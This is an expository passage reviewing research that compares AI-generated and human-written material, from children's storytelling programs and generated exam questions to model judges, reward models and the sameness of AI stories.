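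The four- and five-year-olds responded to both partners in much the same way. Older children answered 93% of Mathemyths' questions, using about 6 words per answer, and 99% of the research assistant's, using about 10. They gave uncertain replies such as "I don't know" 10.9% of the time to Mathemyths and 0.5% of the time to the research assistant. The differences in response rate and length were not statistically significant, but there were only 22 older children.

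The gap in enjoyment wasn't significant either. Children rated their happiness 0.6 points higher with the person, about half a standard deviation. A study with groups of 19 and 16 would detect a real difference of that size only about three times in ten.

Nobody could have blinded this experiment, because children know whether they are talking to a person or a speaker. The experimenters almost certainly knew which one each child had, and they asked the test questions aloud, so their expectations may have affected how much they encouraged a hesitant child. Some children may also have tried harder for a friendly adult than for a machine.

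Children were about five times as likely to be stuck for an answer with Mathemyths as with the research assistant, even though evaluators had scored GPT-4's questions about as highly as the human ones in blind ratings of readability and of how well they got children to think and talk. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the program's questions were sometimes too strange. It asked, for example, how characters could use a cloud to speed up their journey, whereas the research assistant asked how they could get through a traffic circle faster. The program also misheard about 13% of what children told it, a problem the evaluators couldn't have seen in written questions. They did notice some lapses of logic in GPT-4's stories.

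### Before and after Colin

Ye and colleagues tested Colin with 20 children aged 5 to 13 in a single hour-long session, with no comparison group. They scored each child before and after on knowledge of the story's elements, understanding of its key ideas, understanding of the characters' responses, and telling a story of their own. The last three scores rose significantly, by 1.8 to 2.0 standard deviations. The knowledge score did not change significantly, probably because the children already knew the common animals, foods and plants in the stories.

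These gains are much weaker evidence than their size suggests. Children answered the first questions before hearing the story, so any clear telling should have improved their grasp of its message. A parent reading the same story from a book might have produced the same gains. The Mathemyths study also lacked a group without stories, but it did have a human storyteller for comparison.

When Ye and colleagues asked the children to make up a new story with the same message, eight managed it, nine could only retell the original, and three of the youngest could do neither. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the comparisons between GPT-4's text and human text, because the evaluators judged the text without any particular child in mind.

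*Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026) had 38 children each make one story on paper and another with an AI tool that suggested keywords and drew comic-style pictures. Raters scored anonymised versions. Weaker storytellers did better with the tool, especially on creativity and richness, while stronger ones did about as well on those qualities but lost coherence and structure. If the researchers sorted children by their scores on the paper stories, chance would explain part of this pattern, since children who had a bad day on paper would tend to do better on another story even without AI. But the result is plausible, because a child who already has a plot in mind gains little from suggested keywords and may be distracted by them.

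### Open-ended questions in an e-reader

Children in these studies had an adult beside them, but most students encounter generated questions alone with a textbook. In *Open-Ended Questions Need Personalized Feedback*, Van Campenhout, Dittel and colleagues at VitalSource analysed what such students did with questions in the company's e-reader. The data cover 92,719 interactions by 14,696 students between August 2024 and February 2025.

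The program made open-ended questions from templates. A compare-and-contrast prompt asked students to explain the difference between two glossary terms that end in the same word, such as "lactate threshold" and "ventilatory threshold". Another prompt asked them to write an exam question about the section they had just read. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the textbook and wrote feedback. For comparison, the researchers used fill-in-the-blank questions that the program made from sentences in the same books. Instructors assigned the questions in 21 course sections, and elsewhere answering was mostly voluntary.

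| | Fill in the blank | Compare and contrast | Write an exam question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students answering each question, voluntary | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Students answering each question, assigned | 84.5 | 55.5 | 51.7 |
| Right first time, voluntary | 65.9% | 50.6% | Not scored |
| Right first time, assigned | 79.9% | 59.8% | Not scored |
| Not a genuine answer, voluntary | 3.9% | 19.1% | 16.8% |
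| Not a genuine answer, assigned | 6.6% | 15.2% | 11.7% |

Assigning the questions affected participation far more than the type of question did. The figures exaggerate the effect because they show how many students answered, not what share did. More students can answer a question in a textbook assigned to a large class than the same question in a book that a few people consult. Instructors and students also weren't randomized, so scores in the assigned courses may be higher partly because the students were better.

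Students gave far more answers like "idk" or random text to the open-ended questions than to the fill-in-the-blank ones. A panel of teachers would be unlikely to see this problem. They would probably rate a compare-and-contrast question as more demanding and so more valuable, but it has no value to a student who doesn't try to answer it.

Some of these students apparently typed nonsense to get a model answer and then copied it. Among those who followed nonsense with a correct compare-and-contrast answer, the median second answer overlapped with GPT-4o's feedback by more than 80%. In assigned courses, half of these students submitted the second answer within 15 seconds. Van Campenhout and colleagues point out that copying doesn't rule out learning, but it makes a correct second answer poor evidence of understanding.

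GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, judged which compare-and-contrast answers were right and which weren't genuine. The researchers refined its instructions and spot-checked the results but did no formal validation. The study had no human-written questions for comparison, so the data show how students treat this kind of question but not whether a teacher could have written better ones.

### Difficulty and discrimination

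Researchers can compare human and AI questions directly by putting both in a test and analysing the answers. They usually report difficulty as the share of test-takers who answer correctly, so a higher figure means an easier question. Discrimination is how well a question separates stronger from weaker students. A simple measure of it is the correlation between answering the question correctly and the score on the rest of the test. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) emphasises that a hard question need not discriminate well. For example, if the wording is so confusing that everybody guesses, few students answer correctly and the strong ones do no better than the weak.

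The comparisons below all use multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how human-written and AI-written open-ended questions would compare. Comparing those would require someone to score the answers first.

In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues, 2026), 145 medical students in Bonn took a practice exam with 20 questions by a lecturer and 20 by GPT-4o on the same topics. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (2025) describes a similar test with 24 interns and residents, and *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* (2025) also compares the two kinds of question. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (2026) compares 14 questions by faculty with 15 by a version of ChatGPT customised with lecture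 slides and old exam questions.

| Study | Answered correctly, human questions | Answered correctly, AI questions | Discrimination, human questions | Discrimination, AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laupichler and colleagues | 48% | 77% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* | 69% | 78% | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* | 64% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
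| *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* | 81% | 79% | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The AI questions were easier in three of the four studies, though the gap in the third was not statistically significant. In all four, they separated stronger from weaker students (discrimination) almost as well as the human questions did. The studies measured discrimination in different ways, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. The 29-point gap in Bonn comes from a comparison with one lecturer, who may set hard questions.

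Other results are less consistent. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (2026), 159 medical students answered both AI-written and human-written questions. The AI questions were significantly worse at separating stronger students from weaker ones, with a discrimination of 0.19 against 0.29. Three AI questions had negative discrimination, meaning that stronger students were more likely than weaker ones to get them wrong. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* (2026) found hardly any difference in difficulty across 24 pairs of questions on matched topics.

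*LLMs in the Classroom* found the reverse. Students got 83% of the instructor's questions right and 74% of ChatGPT's. For each of 24 questions, the instructor prepared both versions and used one at random. ChatGPT's versions shared more wording with the textbook, so one might expect them to be easier. But the instructor rejected ChatGPT's questions until one passed a two-stage check, which may have removed the easiest.

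*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 1,686 students in 91 American college classes. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote questions from each course's materials, judged and revised them, and kept the ten it rated hardest. Students in 71 classes took these exams. The other 20 classes, all in statistics, got questions from a 2012 practice exam for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a standardised course for American high schools. Neither students nor instructors knew where the questions came from.

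To put different classes on one scale, Isley and colleagues gave everyone the same test of quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester and used a standard model of test answers:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (θ − *b*)))

The AI questions had an average discrimination of 1.3 and an average difficulty of −0.45, compared with 1.2 and 0.35 for the AP questions. Difficulty is on the same scale as student ability, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. On a typical AI question, a student one standard deviation above average would be right 87% of the time, and a student one below average 33%. On a typical AP question, the same students would be right 69% and 17% of the time. Both kinds of question separate the two students by a little over 50 percentage points, but the AI question is easier for both.

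The comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the questions. Isley and colleagues did not assign the exams at random, and the AI exams covered subjects from chemistry to computer science while the AP questions covered only statistics. The AI questions were also tailored to each course, whereas the AP questions were the hardest suitable ones the model had selected from an exam for high-school students.

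### Where ratings and answers disagree

Isley and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 60 papers on generating test questions with language models. Most of the papers didn't analyse how the questions performed with test-takers, so the usual evidence of quality is an expert's opinion. A few studies allow a comparison between expert opinion and test-taker performance.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), experts rated the quality of 17 exam questions by GPT-4o at 4.5 out of 5 on average, and students rated it at 3.8. But the questions were very easy, with an average difficulty of −4.31 and an average discrimination of 0.75. By the formula above, an average student would answer such a question correctly 96% of the time, and a student two standard deviations below average would do so 85% of the time. An exam made of such questions would do little to distinguish students who had understood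 the course from those who hadn't. The paper concludes that GPT-4o's questions can match human ones, although the students took no human-written test.

Shimmei, Uto and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Who Your Students Are*, collected ratings and exam answers for the same questions. An instructor, ChatGPT and a system called AnaQuest wrote the questions for a college course on human–computer interaction. Each question had three statements for students to judge true or false. ChatGPT and AnaQuest both used GPT-4o, but AnaQuest's prompt included students' written answers to open-ended questions from earlier in the course, so that it could base wrong statements on their real misunderstandings.

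Three instructors who didn't know the source rated the questions about equally on five criteria, including whether they were suitably difficult. But when 57 students answered the questions, ChatGPT's wrong statements were easier to spot, so only very weak students tended to believe them, while AnaQuest's were closer to the instructor's. The sample was very small, though, and the team excluded 9 of the 28 questions because their estimated difficulty was too extreme.

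The instructors may have missed this because they knew the answers. Subtly and obviously wrong statements both look wrong to someone who understands the topic, so judging which will tempt a student takes experience with students' mistakes.

Expert ratings and pupils' answers leaned the same way in *From Model to Classroom*, the study of reading questions for Portuguese pupils. Eighteen teachers and educational publishing staff, who didn't know the source of each question, rated the human-written wrong options as the most plausible, at 3.93 out of 5 against 3.61 for the lowest-rated model. They also rated the human-written questions as slightly harder. None of these differences was statistically significant, but only three experts rated each question, and a larger panel might have found a significant difference.

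Students' opinions were no better a guide in Bonn. Laupichler and colleagues asked them to rate each question right after answering it. The students found GPT-4o's questions slightly more relevant to their exam preparation than the lecturer's and about equally well worded, despite the 29-point gap in difficulty. They rated the wording lower when a question was labelled as ChatGPT's, whether or not the label was true.

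Easy questions can be useful in a practice test like the one in Bonn. Recalling something successfully helps people remember it, so questions that three-quarters of students get right may suit practice better than ones that half get wrong. Evaluating questions takes both expert judgment and test data. A question about a trivial detail may still separate strong from weak students, so experts are needed to catch it. Students' answers are needed to show whether a sensible question is too easy.

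### AI-written passages in schools

Teachers are already using AI-written texts without this kind of evidence. Schwartz (2026), in *More Kids Are Learning to Read on AI-Generated Text*, reports that, according to the company, at least 100,000 educators use Project Read, a tool that writes decodable texts (short passages limited to the letter-sound patterns pupils have learned so far). One first-grade teacher in Florida estimates that 75% to 80% of the decodable texts her pupils read are AI-generated. MagicSchool says more than 180,000 educators have used its tool for rewriting texts at a different reading level over the past year.

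Teachers often select and correct what the model produces. Jean Gunderson, a reading specialist in South Dakota, uses a program called Diffit to simplify passages and write comprehension questions. It once wrote a question about why a character disliked playing soccer, although he hadn't played it in the story. In Schwartz's *Using AI-Generated Text in Reading Class?* (2026), Gunderson says that deciding what she wants takes longer than generating it. Pupils in such classes read what a teacher has chosen from several attempts, so a blind comparison of unedited first drafts may underestimate the quality of what they read. A new teacher who can't spot the errors may give pupils worse material.

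A large trial could show how children respond to AI-assisted stories when they choose what to read. Athey, Koutout and Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Writing for Teaching Reading and English as a Second Language (ESL)*, registered a plan to randomise about 8,100 users of a reading app in India to see stories written with AI help, traditionally sourced stories of matching length, or the app's usual selection. The trial was due to run from January to April 2026, and the registration, last updated in March, gives no results. The researchers expected to be able to detect a difference of about 2.4 percentage points between the first two groups in the share of children who open a story. The main outcomes are how many stories children open and finish, which measure interest in the stories, not progress in reading.

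## Model judges and measures of sameness

Because human raters are slow and expensive, some researchers use a language model as the judge. The model gets the same texts and instructions as a person, and returns a score or picks the better text. Computers can also measure how much a model's stories resemble one another, which a rater who reads only one pair can't notice. In comparisons with human raters, model judges do worst when a person wrote one text and a capable model wrote the other, which is the case where a blind comparison most needs them.

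### The case for model judges

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, had three English teachers and four language models each rate 200 stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts and 200 that GPT-2 had written from the same prompts. The teachers scored the human stories higher on all four criteria, for example 3.78 against 2.59 out of 5 for enjoyability. ChatGPT and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 also scored the human stories significantly higher. The two weaker models showed no clear preference.

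A teacher charged $140 to rate 200 stories, while rating them with text-davinci-003 cost less than $5. The human ratings took over a week to collect, and the model's took a few hours. Other researchers can rerun the same model with the same settings, at least until its developer withdraws it, but they can rarely rehire the same raters. Because the model scores each story separately, reading order can't affect its scores.

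The model agreed with the teachers much less about individual stories. Chiang and Lee measured this with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of story pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the human stories, the correlation between text-davinci-003 and the teachers was 0.38 for relevance to the prompt, but only 0.14 to 0.19 for grammar, cohesion and enjoyment. Ignoring ties, the model and the teachers ordered 69% of pairs the same way for relevance and 57% for grammar, while chance would give 50%. The model judge in the study of bit-by-bit instructions also agreed with people far more on instruction-following than on creative quality.

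A model judge that rates single stories poorly can still rank story generators well. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) tested several model judges on 1,056 stories, mostly by older models such as GPT-2, that people had already scored on six criteria. For single stories, the scores of the best judge, StableBeluga-13B, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.25 with the human scores. Averaging cancels a judge's random mistakes, and when the team averaged the scores for each generator and compared the rankings, the correlation rose to 0.70, close to the 0.73 of an individual human rater.

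But averaging doesn't cancel a consistent bias. Chhun and colleagues also had the judges score stories by newer models. One judge, StableBeluga, gave these models average scores of 3.84 to 4.08 and the human stories 3.42, and the researchers concluded that the newer models wrote short stories at least as well as people. No humans rated the new stories, so the conclusion holds only if the judge doesn't favour AI text in general.

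*Art or Artifice?* had already given some reason to doubt model judges, because its model judges' assessments showed no positive correlation with those of the experts. The experts were looking for qualities such as subtext, which are much harder to judge than whether a story came from Reddit or GPT-2.

### Perfect scores for AI stories

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, looked for this bias using much newer models. They took 100 stories from WritingPrompts and had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 write 20 each from other prompts on the forum. A group of 115 people, from professors to readers outside universities, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, rated them too, in a separate request for each story and quality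 so that one score couldn't influence the next. Neither the people nor Llama received any information about the stories' sources.

| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
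| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The human raters found little difference between the two sets. Only the gaps in elaboration and authenticity were statistically significant, and both favoured the AI stories. Llama scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every AI story a 5 on six of them, so those scores don't distinguish better AI stories from worse ones.

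The perfect scores are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because Llama's gap between AI and human stories in overall creativity was 0.10 points, close to the human raters' 0.11. Llama's gap was statistically significant because its scores hardly varied, although the scale's upper limit may have hidden a wider gap. The novelty scores are better evidence, because Llama scored the AI stories 0.70 points higher, while the human raters' gap was 0.15, give or take about 0.25. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so any bias it has is towards AI text in general.

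The human raters and Llama may not have judged the same text. More than 90% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, so anyone who chose Italian read them in an AI's wording. If Llama scored the English originals, it could have penalized clumsy phrasing that the translation had removed.

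Llama also agreed only weakly with the human raters about individual human-written stories, with Kendall correlations of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Part of the reason is that each story had only about 2.2 human ratings. If the agreement between any two raters was 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the formula used above for the lay panels gives the average ratings a reliability of about 0.35. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the opinion of a huge panel would then reach a Kendall correlation of only about 0.4 with these averages. Against that limit, 0.31 for elaboration is respectable, but 0.01 for surprise is essentially no agreement.

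Simpler automatic measures did no better. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a story's wording doesn't appear in a large collection of web text, had a correlation of 0.07 with the human creativity ratings.

Model judges may disagree with people partly because different features raise their scores. Ismayilzada and colleagues had Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rate the same five-sentence stories that experts and non-experts had judged. On average, the models rated the AI stories 4.26 for creativity and the human ones 2.41. Non-experts also preferred the AI stories, but by a smaller margin, while experts preferred the human ones. The models agreed closely with one another (the intraclass correlation was at least 0.86 on the quality ratings), so adding similar judges wouldn't have revealed their disagreement with the experts.

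Like the non-experts' ratings, the models' scores rose with the number of different words in a story. The models gave lower scores to stories whose meaning was further from that of other stories on the same three words, while the experts rated such stories higher. The analysis can't fully separate these features from authorship. The AI stories were wordier and more alike, so anything else that made the models favour AI stories would produce a similar pattern. But if model judges mark down unusual stories, they are poorly suited to detecting when a model keeps repeating itself.

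### Reward models and human stories

Developers also train language models using automated ratings from reward models, which are trained to predict which text people would prefer. If a reward model underrates human writing, training with it may move other models away from the qualities that readers value in that writing.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and general-purpose models on 1,133 sets of four stories, each with one story marked as best. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o did best among the existing models, at 66.3%. Seven of the eight specialised reward models scored below 35%, and four of those did worse than guessing.

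The existing models did worse on the 509 sets where a person had written the best story. One judging method was right 94% of the time when models had written all the stories, but 54% of the time when the best story was human. If it was choosing among four stories, that is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Xia and colleagues' method of building the benchmark probably exaggerates the gap. They presumed the human story in each mixed set was best and asked annotators only to confirm it. They dropped 91 sets where annotators were unsure, and the benchmark contains no set in which an AI story beat a human one. A program that could only recognise human writing would therefore score 100% on the mixed sets. For 394 of the 624 all-AI sets, four language models voted on the ranking before annotators checked it, and their ranking stood if the annotators couldn't decide. A model judge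 that tends to agree with other models has an advantage on those sets. Tutone's raters, who saw stories from the same forum but weren't asked to confirm a presumed winner, found the human and AI stories about equal, though the AI stories came from newer models.

Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and it scored 75.0%. An earlier version, trained directly on human stories against AI ones, scored below 30%. They suspect it had learned surface signs of authorship instead of quality. In about 30,000 of the final pairs, they still labeled a human story as better than an AI's rewrite of it, so the new model may have acquired some bias toward human writing.

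### Winning every pair with the same story

Even an unbiased judge would miss repetition if it saw only one pair at a time. In an invented example, researchers write ten briefs, from a lighthouse keeper's last day at work to a quarrel in a bakery. Ten people write one story each, and a model writes all ten. In every one of the model's stories, the main character finds an old letter, forgives a dead parent and watches the sun rise. Readers give this plot 7 out of 10 the first time they read it and 2 each time after that. They give each human story 5.

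Ten raters read one pair each. All of them prefer the model's story, 7 to 5, and the researchers report a preference share of 100%. Someone who read both collections would score them very differently:

- The model's ten stories: 7 + 9 × 2 = 25 points
- The human writers' ten stories: 10 × 5 = 50 points

The ten raters answered a question about one pair, and the repetition can be seen only by comparing pairs, so none of them made a mistake.

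### How alike the stories are

In *Experimental Narratives*, Beguš (2023) gave 250 online workers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same short prompts about someone falling in love with an artificial human. The workers wrote in 2019, before they could have used a chatbot, and the models wrote 80 stories in 2023. The models' stories typically began with "Once upon a time", introduced a brilliant scientist in a made-up city and ended with a lesson such as "love knows no boundaries". In the workers' stories, a man recreates the woman he lost in a fire, a robot erases its own memory after its owner dies, and two perfect artificial partners meet while shopping and leave their creators for each other.

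GPT-4's stories were less conventional in other ways. A quarter had a same-sex couple, compared with 7% of the workers' stories. The study used very plain prompts. Pohl, who wrote about it for the University of California, notes that many people refine a model's response step by step, which might produce more variety.

Beguš analysed the stories knowing who had written them, so this wasn't a blind test of sameness. The study also compared 250 people with two models that wrote 40 stories each, and a person who wrote 40 stories from the same two sentences would probably repeat themselves too.

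Ismayilzada and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing 60 people with 60 different models from a range of developers. They converted every story into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and calculated the average distance between stories on the same three words. The human stories were further apart than the AI stories. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

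The human stories also scored higher on automatic measures of novelty and surprise, but these are less convincing. The novelty score is the absolute difference between how unrelated a story's main words are and the same figure for all the stories together. A story whose words are unusually closely related would therefore also count as novel.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) comes closest to a blind test of sameness. It uses 44 WritingPrompts prompts, each with two human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote two stories for each prompt. Annotators read three stories on the same prompt, with no information about who wrote them, and chose which of two was closer in plot to the third.

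| Reference story | Choice offered | How often annotators chose the model's story | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a model | A person's story or another by the same model | 100% | 7 |
| By a model | A person's story or one by a different model | 91% | 28 |
| By a person | Another person's story or a model's | 73% | 11 |

The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where a model's story was usually closer to a person's story than another person's story was. This held in only 8 of 11 sets, and coin flips would produce at least 8 about 11% of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel therefore also used an automatic method on 53,240 sets. GPT-5 listed the themes, actions and outcomes of each story, and a program compared the lists using embeddings. This method agreed with the annotators 82% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (86%). When the reference and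 one of the other stories were both by people, the method judged them the closer pair only 30.8% of the time, compared with 80% to 90% for most models when both stories were by the same model.

A little geometry explains how a model's story can be closer to a person's than another person's is. Imagine every story as a point, with the human stories scattered around a centre. Let *d* be their average squared distance from the centre. Then:

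average squared distance between two random human stories = 2*d*

average squared distance from a story at the centre to a human story = *d*

A generic story at the centre is therefore closer to most human stories than they are to one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel think the strongest models write such stories, which would also help explain why individual stories by these models do well with readers.

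They also tried to get more varied stories by showing each model all the earlier stories by the models in its group and telling it to write something as different as possible, but the stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human ones. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, made a clear difference for only one small model. These tests used their least accurate automatic method, which matched the annotators 77% of the time. All the measurements concern plot, so they could miss variety in voice or style.

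### When people borrow a model's ideas

Ideas from an LLM can also make people's stories more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence adventure stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories, one at a time, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI help.

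Access to one AI-generated idea raised the ratings for novelty by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Writers who scored as least creative on a word-association test gained most. But the stories in the groups with AI help were more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, the average story was 0.87 points closer to the rest of its group with one idea and 0.72 points closer with five.

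It is hard to tell whether a reader would notice a difference of that size. Doshi and Hauser note that it is about a tenth of the range among stories by people working alone, but a range depends only on the two most extreme stories. Still, the raters found the individual stories more novel even though the group became less varied. Readers judge novelty against what they expect a story to be like, and each rater had read only six of the 293 stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer gains from using AI while readers get a less varied set of stories.

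### Showing raters more than one story

A blind study could catch repetition by showing each rater several stories from the same source. For example, researchers could give each rater two unlabelled sets of five stories, one written by a model and one by people, using the same five briefs. They could ask which set is more varied and which the rater would rather read as a collection. With 300-word stories, each rater would read 3,000 words.

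The researchers would have to decide whether the human set should come from five writers or one. A set from five writers would suit a magazine editor choosing between a model and open submissions, while a set from one would suit a publisher who might otherwise commission a single author for a series. Including both sets would show how much of the model's sameness is typical of any single author.

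A cheaper method is to keep single-story ratings and vary the order. Each rater reads six stories from one source, one at a time and in random order, and the researchers compare the ratings of stories read first with those read last. Suppose that a model's stories average 4.0 when read first and 3.2 when read sixth, while human stories go from 3.6 to 3.5. Tiredness should lower both, so the extra drop of 0.7 points estimates how much the model's repetition lowers its ratings. In this invented example, the model's stories are rated above the human stories when read first but below them when read sixth.

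Researchers could also have the model write several drafts from each brief. Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected only one excerpt per author from each prompted model, so their data can't show whether a second attempt would have been nearly identical. The same methods would suit questions about a reading passage, because a teacher usually needs several different ones.

Showing raters whole sets of stories makes blinding harder, though, because someone who reads five stories that all include a letter and a sunrise may guess that a program wrote them. One panel could therefore rate single stories while another rates the sets.
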